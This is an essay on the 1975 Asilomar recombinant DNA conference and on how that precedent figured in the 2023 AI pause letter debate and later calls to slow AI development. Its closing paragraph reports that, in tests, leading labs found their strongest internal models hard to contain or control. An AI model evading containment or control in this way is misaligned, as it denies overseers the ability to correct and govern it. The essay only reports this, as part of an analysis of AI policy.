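# The Asilomar precedent in the 2023 AI pause letter debate and at the 2025 anniversary meeting

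## The 1974 moratorium and the 1975 Asilomar conference

The Asilomar conference was an international meeting on the safety of recombinant DNA research, held from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. About 150 people attended, most of them molecular biologists. In July 1974, a committee of American scientists had called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. Those at the conference ended that halt and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could go ahead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation, cited these events to support its call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That comparison depends largely on which experiments stopped in 1974 and the conditions under which they resumed.

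Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They cut the DNA with an enzyme that leaves short "sticky" ends, and pieces with matching ends will join. To copy the result, they put it into a living cell (the host), usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*. A vector carries the foreign piece into the host. The vector is either a virus or a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own.

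### From a tumour virus to the Berg letter

The alarm began with an experiment planned in the laboratory of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg. In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student there, began work on SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Yi (2025) recounts that she proposed to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid and put the product into bacteria. When she described the plan at a workshop in June 1971, the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. SV40 could make human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and Berg's group meant to put its genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that step in the autumn, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the account of a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). His group did make a hybrid of SV40 and bacterial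 DNA in 1972, according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair in the magazine Distillations.

Berg also arranged a meeting at Asilomar in January 1973 on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists attended. Historians sometimes call the meeting Asilomar I, but its published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA experiments.

Berg's method was laborious, and few laboratories could have copied it. Within months, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had an easier one. They used a single enzyme to join two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*, which replicated it. Berg later said the new technique "made it possible for anybody to do anything."

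Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual research meeting in New Hampshire. Two attendees asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, drafted the letter. They wrote that no hazard had yet been established but that it was prudent to take the possibility seriously, and they asked the Academy to set up a committee. *Asilomar* (Baltimore, 2017) reproduces most of the letter. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. Their conclusions became the Berg letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which *Science* published on 26 July. Its eleven signatories included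 Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, so several of the people calling for the halt were giving up experiments of their own.

### What the 1974 moratorium covered

The signatories asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- **Type 1** was the construction of new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains lacked. It also covered new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature.
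- **Type 2** was the linking of DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they cause cancer, to plasmids or to other viral DNA that can copy itself. Bacteria carrying such DNA might spread among people and raise the incidence of cancer or other diseases.

The signatories made a milder request about animal DNA in general. Because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses, they asked researchers to weigh carefully any plan to join animal DNA to bacterial plasmids or to bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They wrote that such experiments "should not be undertaken lightly", but did not ask anyone to postpone them. This request covered two lines of work that they cited as recent achievements: copying toad DNA in *E. coli* and inserting fruit-fly DNA into plasmids and phages. They set no restriction on joining DNA from harmless bacteria where the result carried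 no new resistance or toxin genes.

Some recombinant DNA research therefore continued, though it is often said that all of it stopped. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the letter as "requesting a moratorium on rDNA research", and The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* uses nearly the same words. The conference organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) is more exact. It refers to a "pause in certain aspects of research" and to the "more limited conduct of research" then under way.

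Some laboratories may have restricted their research more than the signatories asked. Distillations reports that research around the world was "officially or unofficially put on ice", and Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. There was also confusion because *Nature* dropped a word when it printed the letter, and the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson thought it banned a long-standing line of his own research.

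The request went to "scientists throughout the world", but nobody had the power to enforce it. The Academy could only endorse the letter, and, as Baltimore notes, no body could make countries follow any rules that emerged. The signatories asked the director of NIH, which paid for much of the research, to set up an advisory committee that would oversee experiments on the hazards, find ways to keep the molecules from spreading, and write guidelines. They did not ask NIH to withhold grants. Despite the lack of enforcement, Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that the moratorium was "universally observed"; Baltimore makes an exception for the Soviet Union. All three helped to organise the 1975 conference, and the letter made no provision for checking laboratories, so their testimony shows only that they knew of no other violation.

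The Berg letter gave no end date for the deferral, which was to last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". The signatories set an international meeting for early 1975 to review the situation. The moratorium lasted a little over seven months, from its announcement at a press conference on 18 July 1974 to the last day of the 1975 conference.

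### Who met at Asilomar, and what they left out

Published head counts for the conference range from about 140 to 155, mainly because only some include the press. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues give the fullest count in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*: 83 people from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from comparable institutions abroad, and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited scientists who were doing or considering recombinant DNA experiments and experts on the possible hazards, and Berg settled the final list. A few lawyers also attended. Reporters could attend on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting was over.

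Nobody at the conference represented the general public, and some scientists objected. On the third morning, participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People. The signatories, who included working molecular biologists, wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say in the decision. Participants did not formally discuss the letter.

The organisers also limited the agenda to whether the experiments might harm laboratory workers, the public or the environment. They left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings for another time. Berg and Singer defend the omission of the wider ethical and legal questions. They say it was deliberate, because time was short and the applications seemed speculative and remote. One working group nevertheless warned about military uses in its report and recommended a ban by treaty, according to *The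 Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI.

David Baltimore, a virologist and one of the organisers, opened the meeting by telling participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Most of the meeting consisted of technical talks and quarrels over draft rules from three working groups. By the third day, this attempt at scientific self-regulation, in which researchers draw up the rules for their own research, was close to failing. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted without the detailed restrictions that the working group on plasmids had proposed. That evening the lawyers described the court cases that might follow if someone fell ill. Berg recalled that they "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers wrote a draft statement overnight.

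On the final morning Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, forced an early show of hands on a single proposition: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed. Participants then argued over the details for hours, and at noon Berg put the whole provisional statement to a vote. Four or five people opposed it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen said he could not support a text whose final wording he had not seen.

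### Containment in place of the halt

The participants had not met the first of the letter's two conditions, a better evaluation of the hazards. In the final text, Berg and colleagues admitted that this evaluation had proved extremely difficult, and gave their own ignorance as the reason for caution. The work could resume because they had a way to meet the second condition, preventing spread, which they called containment. Physical containment meant barriers and working practices that keep organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment, which Brenner championed at the meeting, meant using hosts and vectors too weak to survive outside it.

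The rule was that the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organisers described four levels:

- **Minimal risk** called for the ordinary practice of a clinical microbiology laboratory, with coats, disinfection, and no eating or smoking.
- **Low risk** added a ban on pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, and safety cabinets for any procedure likely to throw droplets into the air.
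- **Moderate risk** added gloves, filters on vacuum lines and air pressure below that of the surroundings, so that air flows inwards. Researchers also had to use weakened hosts and vectors.
- **High risk** meant an isolated suite with air locks, showers on leaving, and treatment of exhaust air and waste, together with hosts and vectors that had passed rigorous tests.

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference thought that copying random DNA fragments from animals and other complex organisms in *E. coli* was the hardest case to judge. They were most wary of DNA from warm-blooded animals, because it was the most likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. A researcher who wanted to copy random fragments of mouse DNA would therefore have needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a host and vector whose growth outside the laboratory was demonstrably restricted. Such strains were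 still under development in February 1975, so the researcher would have had to wait for them. Once the researcher had isolated a fragment and fully characterised it, existing vectors were acceptable, at first under moderate-risk conditions and later, as safer vectors appeared, under low-risk ones. Work on random fragments of frog DNA could start at once in a low-risk laboratory, with the safest host and vector available.

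Under the 1974 moratorium, the mouse experiment had required only careful thought. The conference therefore tightened the rules for some work while allowing other work that had been halted to resume.

| Experiment | Berg letter, July 1974 | Summary statement, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying toxin genes in bacteria | Defer | Still defer |
| Extending the antibiotic resistance of bacteria that cause human disease | Defer, unless the combination exists in nature | Moderate or high risk, depending on the organism |
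| Linking animal-virus DNA to a bacterial vector | Defer | Moderate risk, with weakened hosts and vectors; existing vectors for some purified, harmless segments |
| Copying random DNA fragments from mammals or birds | Weigh carefully | Moderate risk, with weakened hosts and vectors |
| Copying DNA from frogs or flies | Weigh carefully | Low risk, unless the product is dangerous |
| Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | No restriction, unless it adds resistance or toxin genes | Minimal risk, or stricter if a hazard is likely |

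The organisers also ruled out, for the time being, copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms and growing more than ten litres of any culture able to make a harmful product. They presented all of these rankings as provisional. Estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", they wrote, and they expected to move experiments up or down the scale as evidence came in.

### From the conference to the NIH guidelines

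Like the signatories of the Berg letter, the conference had no power to enforce its recommendations. Its draft statement included a section on monitoring compliance, but the participants never discussed it, and the organisers dropped it from the published version because it applied mainly to American institutions. NIH, as the funder, gave the recommendations force. On 28 February 1975, the day after the conference closed, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee held its first meeting and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support.

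On 23 June 1976, sixteen months after the conference, NIH (1976) announced permanent guidelines that replaced the Asilomar recommendations and were stricter. They continued to match containment to risk, barred certain experiments for the time being, and, as NIH explained in its draft environmental assessment that year, prohibited the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

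At first these guidelines bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies later agreed to require them of the researchers they funded, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), but the guidelines never became law. Agencies could enforce them only through grants, so companies using their own money did not have to comply, though Grace found that industry did so voluntarily. Because the guidelines were not law, they were also easier to loosen. Fredrickson dates the first substantial relaxation to the end of 1978, and Berg and Singer write that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated.

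## What the 2023 pause letter said about earlier pauses

Almost half a century after the Berg letter asked researchers to stop some of their work, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. (Training is the stage at which a model learns from data.) OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, eight days before. The letter asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". The letter used "moratorium" to mean action by governments, whereas the 1974 moratorium was voluntary.

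The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", with outside experts auditing the results. They also listed slower tasks for governments, such as setting up AI regulators and tracking large pools of computing power. They did not ask for a halt to AI development in general.

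Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit organisations. The other signatories, who included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, did not help draft it. FLI suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by a limit on the total computation in a training run, and conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months.

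The signatories argued from precedent in two sentences near the end of the letter. They wrote that society "has hit pause on other technologies" that might have had catastrophic effects, and that it could do the same with AI. The letter's fifth footnote gives four examples: human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics. FLI supplied no dates or sources for them and did not explain who had stopped doing what. Recombinant DNA is not among them, but FLI introduced the list with "examples include" and so did not present it as complete.

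### The Asilomar AI Principles

The pause letter's opening paragraph mentions "Asilomar", but only in reference to the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. FLI drew up these 23 principles around a conference on beneficial AI that it held at Asilomar that January. It chose the site because of the 1975 conference, according to Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*.

The organisers drafted a list of principles from published reports on AI and revised it after surveying the invitees. At the conference, small groups proposed changes and sometimes several competing versions of one principle. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), a final survey measured support for each version, and the organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported. The principles are voluntary, and none calls for a pause.

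The pause letter quotes the "Importance" principle, which holds that advanced AI might bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and needs a matching level of planning. The signatories used the principle as a standard that the laboratories were failing to meet, not as evidence that a pause could work.

### The FAQ's answer, clause by clause

FLI introduced the comparison with the 1975 conference in its FAQ of 31 March. It answered the question "Have we really done something like this before?" with "Look no further than the 1975 Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA." FLI noted that the FAQ did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, so signing the letter did not mean endorsing the comparison. The rest of the answer is three sentences long and partly inaccurate.

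FLI wrote that scientists "had halted experiments using recombinant DNA technology" because of potential hazards "in the 60's and 70's". There were no such experiments in the 1960s, because researchers made the first recombinant molecules in 1972. The halt began in July 1974. Concern about one of the hazards, the monkey virus SV40, did begin earlier. Fredrickson recounts that scientists isolated the virus in 1960 and then found it in batches of polio vaccine, and that a survey in 1961–1962 showed that many of the people vaccinated had antibodies to it. FLI may have had this in mind, but the worry at the time was about contaminated vaccine. The phrase "halted experiments" is correct only for the two types of experiment that the Berg letter asked scientists to defer.

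According to the FAQ, the conference then allowed "leading scientists and government experts to prohibit certain experiments" and to design rules for the rest. Government employees did take part. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, rejected his working group's lenient proposals on animal viruses and wrote his own minority report. NIH and the National Science Foundation, another federal funder, had also sent observers to the planning meeting. But the participants came as individuals, not as delegates of any organisation. No one there could prohibit an experiment, because the recommendations had no force until NIH attached them to its grants. Harold Green, a lawyer who spoke on the first day, told the scientists that the government would ultimately settle public policy on the matter.

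FLI wrote in its answer that the rules led to "huge progress in biotechnology" and that stepping back can build public trust in scientists and "subsequently accelerate progress". The National Library of Medicine's account partly supports this. It says the moratorium "slowed progress briefly", but that a common set of rules then helped research move forward safely, and that the scientists' conduct did much to calm the public. Berg, too, told Grace that scientists won trust by raising the dangers themselves.

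Trust did not follow immediately, however. Fredrickson describes "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" after the conference, with angry public meetings, bills in Congress and attempts to stop the research through the courts. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own temporary ban. Researchers also had to persuade their universities to pay for secure laboratories before they could do some of the work. Biotechnology made huge progress in the following decades, but nobody can say how fast it would have advanced without the moratorium. The history supports the weaker claim that a short halt to some experiments did no lasting damage to the field.

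### The four examples in the footnote

The examples in the pause letter itself differ widely in who stopped, how, and for how long.

| Example | Who stopped, and how | Duration | Business given up | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning a human being | Governments, mostly by law | Since the late 1990s | None | None proven |
| Human germline modification | Governments by law; scientists by agreement | Since the 1990s in parts of Europe | Little or none | Three children in China |
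| Gain-of-function research | Flu researchers by choice; later the US government, by withholding funds | One year; then three years and two months | Little; mostly public research | None established, but one long dispute |
| Eugenics | Governments, by ending programmes and repealing laws | Meant to be permanent | Not applicable | Not applicable |

**Human cloning** became a practical prospect in February 1997, when Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings and asked privately funded scientists to hold off. In 2001 Britain made it a crime to implant a cloned embryo in a woman, and many other countries passed similar bans. Several US states have also passed bans, but Congress never has. In 2002 a company with ties to a religious sect announced the birth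 of a cloned baby but never produced proof.

These bans cover the birth of cloned people but allow some research. Britain lets licensed scientists clone embryos for study, and in 2013 a team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. Besides moral revulsion, the method's low success rate was an obstacle. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so anyone who tried the method on people would have had to expect many failures.

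**Human germline modification** means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in a way that later generations inherit. Germany outlawed it in 1990, and a 1997 European treaty forbids it. Both bans came well before anyone could edit an embryo precisely. According to Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, Berg helped to organise a meeting in 2015, after precise tools arrived, that was modelled on Asilomar but gave ethicists a larger role. The participants strongly discouraged attempting to create edited babies but supported laboratory research.

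In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Chinese guidelines already forbade the procedure, and a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019. Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists had meanwhile called for a global moratorium on creating such children, since none existed. The case shows that one determined scientist could break the restraint and that a state could punish him for it. The 1974 moratorium had no provision for punishment.

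**Gain-of-function research** is the only example that was paused in the ordinary sense, with a beginning, an end and new rules for resuming. The term covers experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial ones make dangerous viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. After laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, 39 influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days. They later extended the pause to a year.

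The US government imposed a longer pause on 17 October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and asked scientists already doing such work to suspend it voluntarily. NIH soon exempted some of the projects. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the US health department began to require a special review before funding such experiments. Officials later approved further work by both bird flu laboratories. Critics have argued that NIH-funded research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan should have fallen under the pause, but NIH has denied this.

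When FLI published its letter in March 2023, the American pause had been over for five years and the research was legal subject to review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research until a stricter policy was in place, and to end support for it in countries such as China and Iran. Like the 2014 pause, this order works mainly through grants, and a company that paid for its own experiments could have continued them throughout the earlier pause.

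**Eugenics** fits the footnote badly. It was a movement to "improve" the human population by controlling who had children, and governments pursued it with ordinary surgery and marriage laws. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws that began with Indiana's in 1907, and some programmes ran into the 1970s. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. Governments gave up these programmes after decades of harm, and few people hope to see them resume, whereas the signatories wanted a temporary halt to AI before the harm occurred. Eugenics is a precedent only in the looser sense that societies can reject something that is technically easy to do.

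The restrictions on cloning and germline modification are better described as prohibitions than as pauses, and they support the idea that a society can decline to use a technology. But neither required an established industry to stop selling or developing a product. The restrictions on gain-of-function research did not either, since they burdened grant-funded laboratories.

### A misquotation

A later essay by Michael Rogers, a journalist who had covered the 1975 conference, misquotes the letter. The *Los Angeles Times* published the essay in June 2023. In the version reprinted on his website, *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI* (Rogers 2023), he writes that the signatories warned of a possible "AI extinction event"; the quotation marks are his. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The nearest passages are questions, such as whether to develop "nonhuman minds that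 might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization".

Rogers may have been thinking of a different document. On 30 May 2023, less than four weeks before his essay appeared, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that named "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it contained no call for a pause.

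### What FLI argued afterwards

No laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter, and no government ordered one. A year later, FLI's executive director, Aguirre (2024), acknowledged in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused. If anything they have sped up". By then the letter had more than 30,000 signatures. Aguirre pointed to new government activity, including an American executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act, and concluded that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside". His precedent was aviation, where a federal regulator had made flying both safe and convenient.

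FLI's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, had already moved toward a similar position. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), a September 2023 interview for the news site Semafor, he said he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He said his main aim had been to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down. He gave this account six months after the letter, and it fits poorly with the letter's use of the word "immediately", but it suggests that FLI expected more from the public debate than from the laboratories.

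Tegmark still took his model from biology, but he now pointed to a regulator instead of a conference of scientists. He wanted an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. He argued that governments should "just copy what biologists have done", and that safety standards would then lead to pauses because companies would have to wait until they could meet them. Albergotti objected that a dangerous AI system would already exist by the time anyone could test it. Tegmark answered that in gain-of-function research the government closely oversees even the experiments. When Albergotti replied that a laboratory leak had killed many people anyway, Tegmark took this as a reason for stronger rules. Both men overstated their case, since the origin of the Covid-19 pandemic remains in dispute and the American review of gain-of-function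 experiments applied mainly to federally funded research.

By October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had gone beyond asking for a pause. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing AI far more capable than people until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement had about 134,000 signatures by 2026. It sets no minimum period, unlike the pause letter, which specified six months. The Berg letter of 1974 also set conditions for ending its halt, but public consent was not one of them.

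Tegmark defended the new demand with an example from the old footnote, human cloning. In *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, an interview for the American radio programme The World, he argued that cloning could have made a great deal of money. But after discussion "in the '70s", he said, scientists and the public found it disgusting, and it was "super stigmatized and eventually banned". He concluded, "We've stopped a lot of very profitable tech before. We can do it again."

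People debated human cloning in the 1970s, but nobody could yet clone a mammal from an adult cell. The main wave of bans came about twenty years later, after Dolly the sheep was cloned. The profits were also hypothetical, since no company had a working product to withdraw when governments banned cloning human beings.

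## Whether the Asilomar precedent supports a pause on AI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited the 1975 conference to show that people had done "something like this before". It did not explain how the earlier case supported its own proposal. The argument needs four premises:

1. Scientists halted a line of research over a hazard that nobody had demonstrated, and the halt held.
2. The halt did good.
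3. AI resembles recombinant DNA in the respects that mattered.
4. The people who set the terms had the standing to do so.

The fact that the 1974 moratorium held is almost enough to show that researchers can stop promising work before it has harmed anyone. The stronger conclusion, that the pause proposed in 2023 would have worked and done more good than harm, requires all four premises.

### How much scientists gave up

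As far as the organisers knew, scientists outside the Soviet Union observed the moratorium, which is enough to support the weak conclusion. Grace emphasises that it took little formal authority. The scientists who raised the alarm had no official duty to look for hazards, and others complied mostly because of social pressure.

However, the scientists who paused gave up little. The Berg committee kept its list of experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it, and most of the field's work continued. Grace doubts that the same people would have stopped a large share of their research if the danger had looked worse. Many were eager to return to their experiments, and a significant minority believed that nobody should ever constrain science. A short halt to two types of experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether researchers would accept a greater sacrifice. Under the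 pause letter's proposal, existing AI products and most AI research would have continued, but the leading companies would have stopped their most important project.

### Whether the halt did any good

Rogers, the journalist who covered the conference, writes that the resulting rules "have worked well enough" and points out that no genetic engineering disaster has followed. Quartz quotes Berg's view that the rules "proved remarkably effective". But one would also expect no disaster if the experiments had never been dangerous.

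The later history of the NIH guidelines helps distinguish between these explanations. If the rules had been preventing disasters, accidents should have become more common as NIH relaxed them. But Berg and Singer report that by 1995 researchers had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and that good high schools included such work in the curriculum. Scientists had also learned that species exchange DNA in nature, so moving genes between them was less novel than it had seemed. The weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory were hardier than their designers believed, according to Grace, yet no outbreak followed.

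The danger was therefore probably small. Berg and Singer themselves accept that the scientists who saw no risk in 1975 were right, and Grace calls the dangers "close to non-existent". This conclusion applies best to the ordinary experiments that NIH exempted from its controls. NIH kept stricter rules for some of the most worrying work, such as copying the genes for potent toxins, so we know less about what would have happened without those rules.

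Defenders of the moratorium can reply that a precaution should be judged by what people knew when they took it. A driver who wears a seat belt and never crashes was not wrong to wear it. As Grace notes, scientists who urged caution in 1974 did not have to think a disaster was likely, since a small chance of a very large harm can justify a delay. Scientists still dispute whether those who urged caution should have known better at the time. On balance the reply is convincing, because the halt was short and narrow, and there were almost no data on the question it addressed.

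But this reply defends only the decision to take a precaution. FLI's strong conclusion also requires evidence that the precaution would have worked against a real danger. Grace illustrates the problem with a laboratory from which organisms escape about once a month. Safety rules that halve the chance of an outbreak are valuable if the organism causes a brief stomach ache. If the first outbreak would destroy civilisation, the same rules delay that outbreak by about a month, and the 1975 rules were never tested against a danger of that kind.

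Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, argues against a pause by citing failed predictions of catastrophe, including Bertrand Russell's 1963 estimate that the odds were about three to one against humans surviving to the end of the century. He argues that the pause letter's proposal would require "nearly perfect foresight", because it would allow powerful AI only once people are confident that its effects will be positive. He thinks developers should learn by trial and error instead.

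A list of failed predictions of extinction proves little, since nobody would be left to record a correct one. Trial and error also works only if people survive the errors, and whether they would is in dispute. But Bailey's doubts about foresight do count against the protocols that FLI wanted laboratories to write in six months. The experts of 1975 misjudged both the hazard and the strength of one of their main safeguards, even though biologists had studied the bacteria involved for decades.

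The conference had some benefits that did not depend on the size of the danger. Recombinant DNA had attracted scientists from other fields who had never learned to handle microbes safely, and the new rules forced them to learn. But Grace also reports that Baltimore thought worry about engineered weapons had probably drawn attention away from natural ones, which he considered more effective.

### The two halts compared

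| | The 1974 moratorium | The pause proposed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who called for it | Eleven scientists, some of whom did such experiments | FLI, with AI researchers, executives and public figures as signatories |
| Who had to stop | Scientists throughout the world, mostly in public institutions | All AI laboratories; in practice, the few able to train such systems |
| What had to stop | Two types of experiment | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
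| Length | No fixed term; a little over seven months in practice | At least six months |
| Exit condition | Better evaluation of the hazards, or adequate ways to prevent spread | No explicit condition; laboratories were to adopt shared safety protocols during the pause |
| Enforcement | None | Public verification, with a government moratorium if laboratories did not act quickly |
| Commercial stakes | Mostly in the future; one patent application | Immediate; companies were already selling AI products |

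The most common objection to the comparison concerns commercial stakes. In 1974, most recombinant DNA scientists worked in public institutions, which Berg thought made it easier for them to meet and speak openly. Most AI scientists work for companies. Quartz gives the example of OpenAI, which withheld details of how it trained GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. Rogers adds that companies are harder to regulate than universities. NIH could influence researchers through its grants, whereas private money pays for the largest AI models.

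Berg himself doubted that the approach would work in such conditions. In 2008 he wrote in *Nature* that scientists at publicly funded institutions should agree with the public on regulation as early as possible, and warned that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late". Blue and Hogan quote this passage to argue against FLI's use of Asilomar. The astronomer Martin Rees told Grace that tougher competition and commercial pressure would make a voluntary consensus harder to reach today, and that the small size of the field had helped in 1975.

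Commerce already played some part in 1974, however. In November of that year, while the moratorium was in force, Stanford applied for a patent on the technique developed by Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the Berg letter. According to Cobb's *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), Berg was horrified when he learned of the plan a few weeks before the conference. Cobb, who has written a history of genetic engineering, argues that if the news had come out, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and the patent eventually earned Cohen's and Boyer's universities about $255 million.

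Scientists can therefore restrain themselves even when some of them stand to profit. But at the time of Asilomar, the profits were still distant. Berg and Singer write that products began to arrive steadily only in the mid-1980s. OpenAI, by contrast, was already charging customers for access to GPT-4 when FLI called for a pause.

Grace found that the biotechnology companies that voluntarily followed the NIH guidelines did so more strictly than most universities. They had more money for safety and strong incentives to comply. This weakens the claim that businesses cannot accept voluntary limits. But these companies kept working under safety rules, which is easier than stopping. Berg also told Grace that political interest in banning the research faded once people saw its commercial prospects.

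### How many laboratories would have to agree

The Future of Life Institute's FAQ addressed the objection that AI is too large a field to pause. It said that the proposal affected only "a very small pool of actors", since few organisations could train a model more powerful than GPT-4. The institute also thought that the companies might welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

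FLI had a stronger argument than Rogers about how many organisations would have to stop. Rogers writes of "hundreds of companies", but he is counting everyone who does AI research. The group that would have to stop was arguably smaller than the group of biologists in 1974, since Boyer and Cohen's technique was cheap enough for many laboratories to use.

Having few participants makes an agreement easier to negotiate but does not remove the incentive to break it. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported that Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his work on deep learning, objected in March 2023 that there was "no realistic way to implement a moratorium" unless governments stepped in. He also thought governments should not step in, because pausing a technology they did not understand would be anti-competitive and "awful innovation policy". According to Fortune (2023), he pointed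 to the good new applications were doing in education, health care and food.

FLI had already partly conceded Ng's point about enforcement by naming governments as the fallback. This weakens its appeal to Asilomar, because the 1974 moratorium succeeded without a government order. The US government's 2014 suspension of funding for gain-of-function research is a closer precedent for a state-enforced AI pause. The 1974 moratorium offers little evidence about whether such a pause would be good policy.

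Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of an industry-funded think tank, objected that a pause would allow China "to gain an advantage". FLI replied that six months was not long enough for other countries to catch up. That is plausible for a pause of exactly six months, but six months was the letter's minimum, and a pause lasting until laboratories could meet its safety standard would have had no predictable length.

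### What changed by 2026

When Grace compared the two cases in 2015, they differed most in timing. The biologists could do the experiments in question immediately, while people working on AI safety were preparing for dangers fifteen or more years away. Leading biologists had also been quicker to act on recombinant DNA than leading AI researchers were to act on AI. Both differences had narrowed greatly by 2026.

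*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, said that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to control the results. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day in early December.

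Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In tests, both companies had found such models hard to contain or control. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

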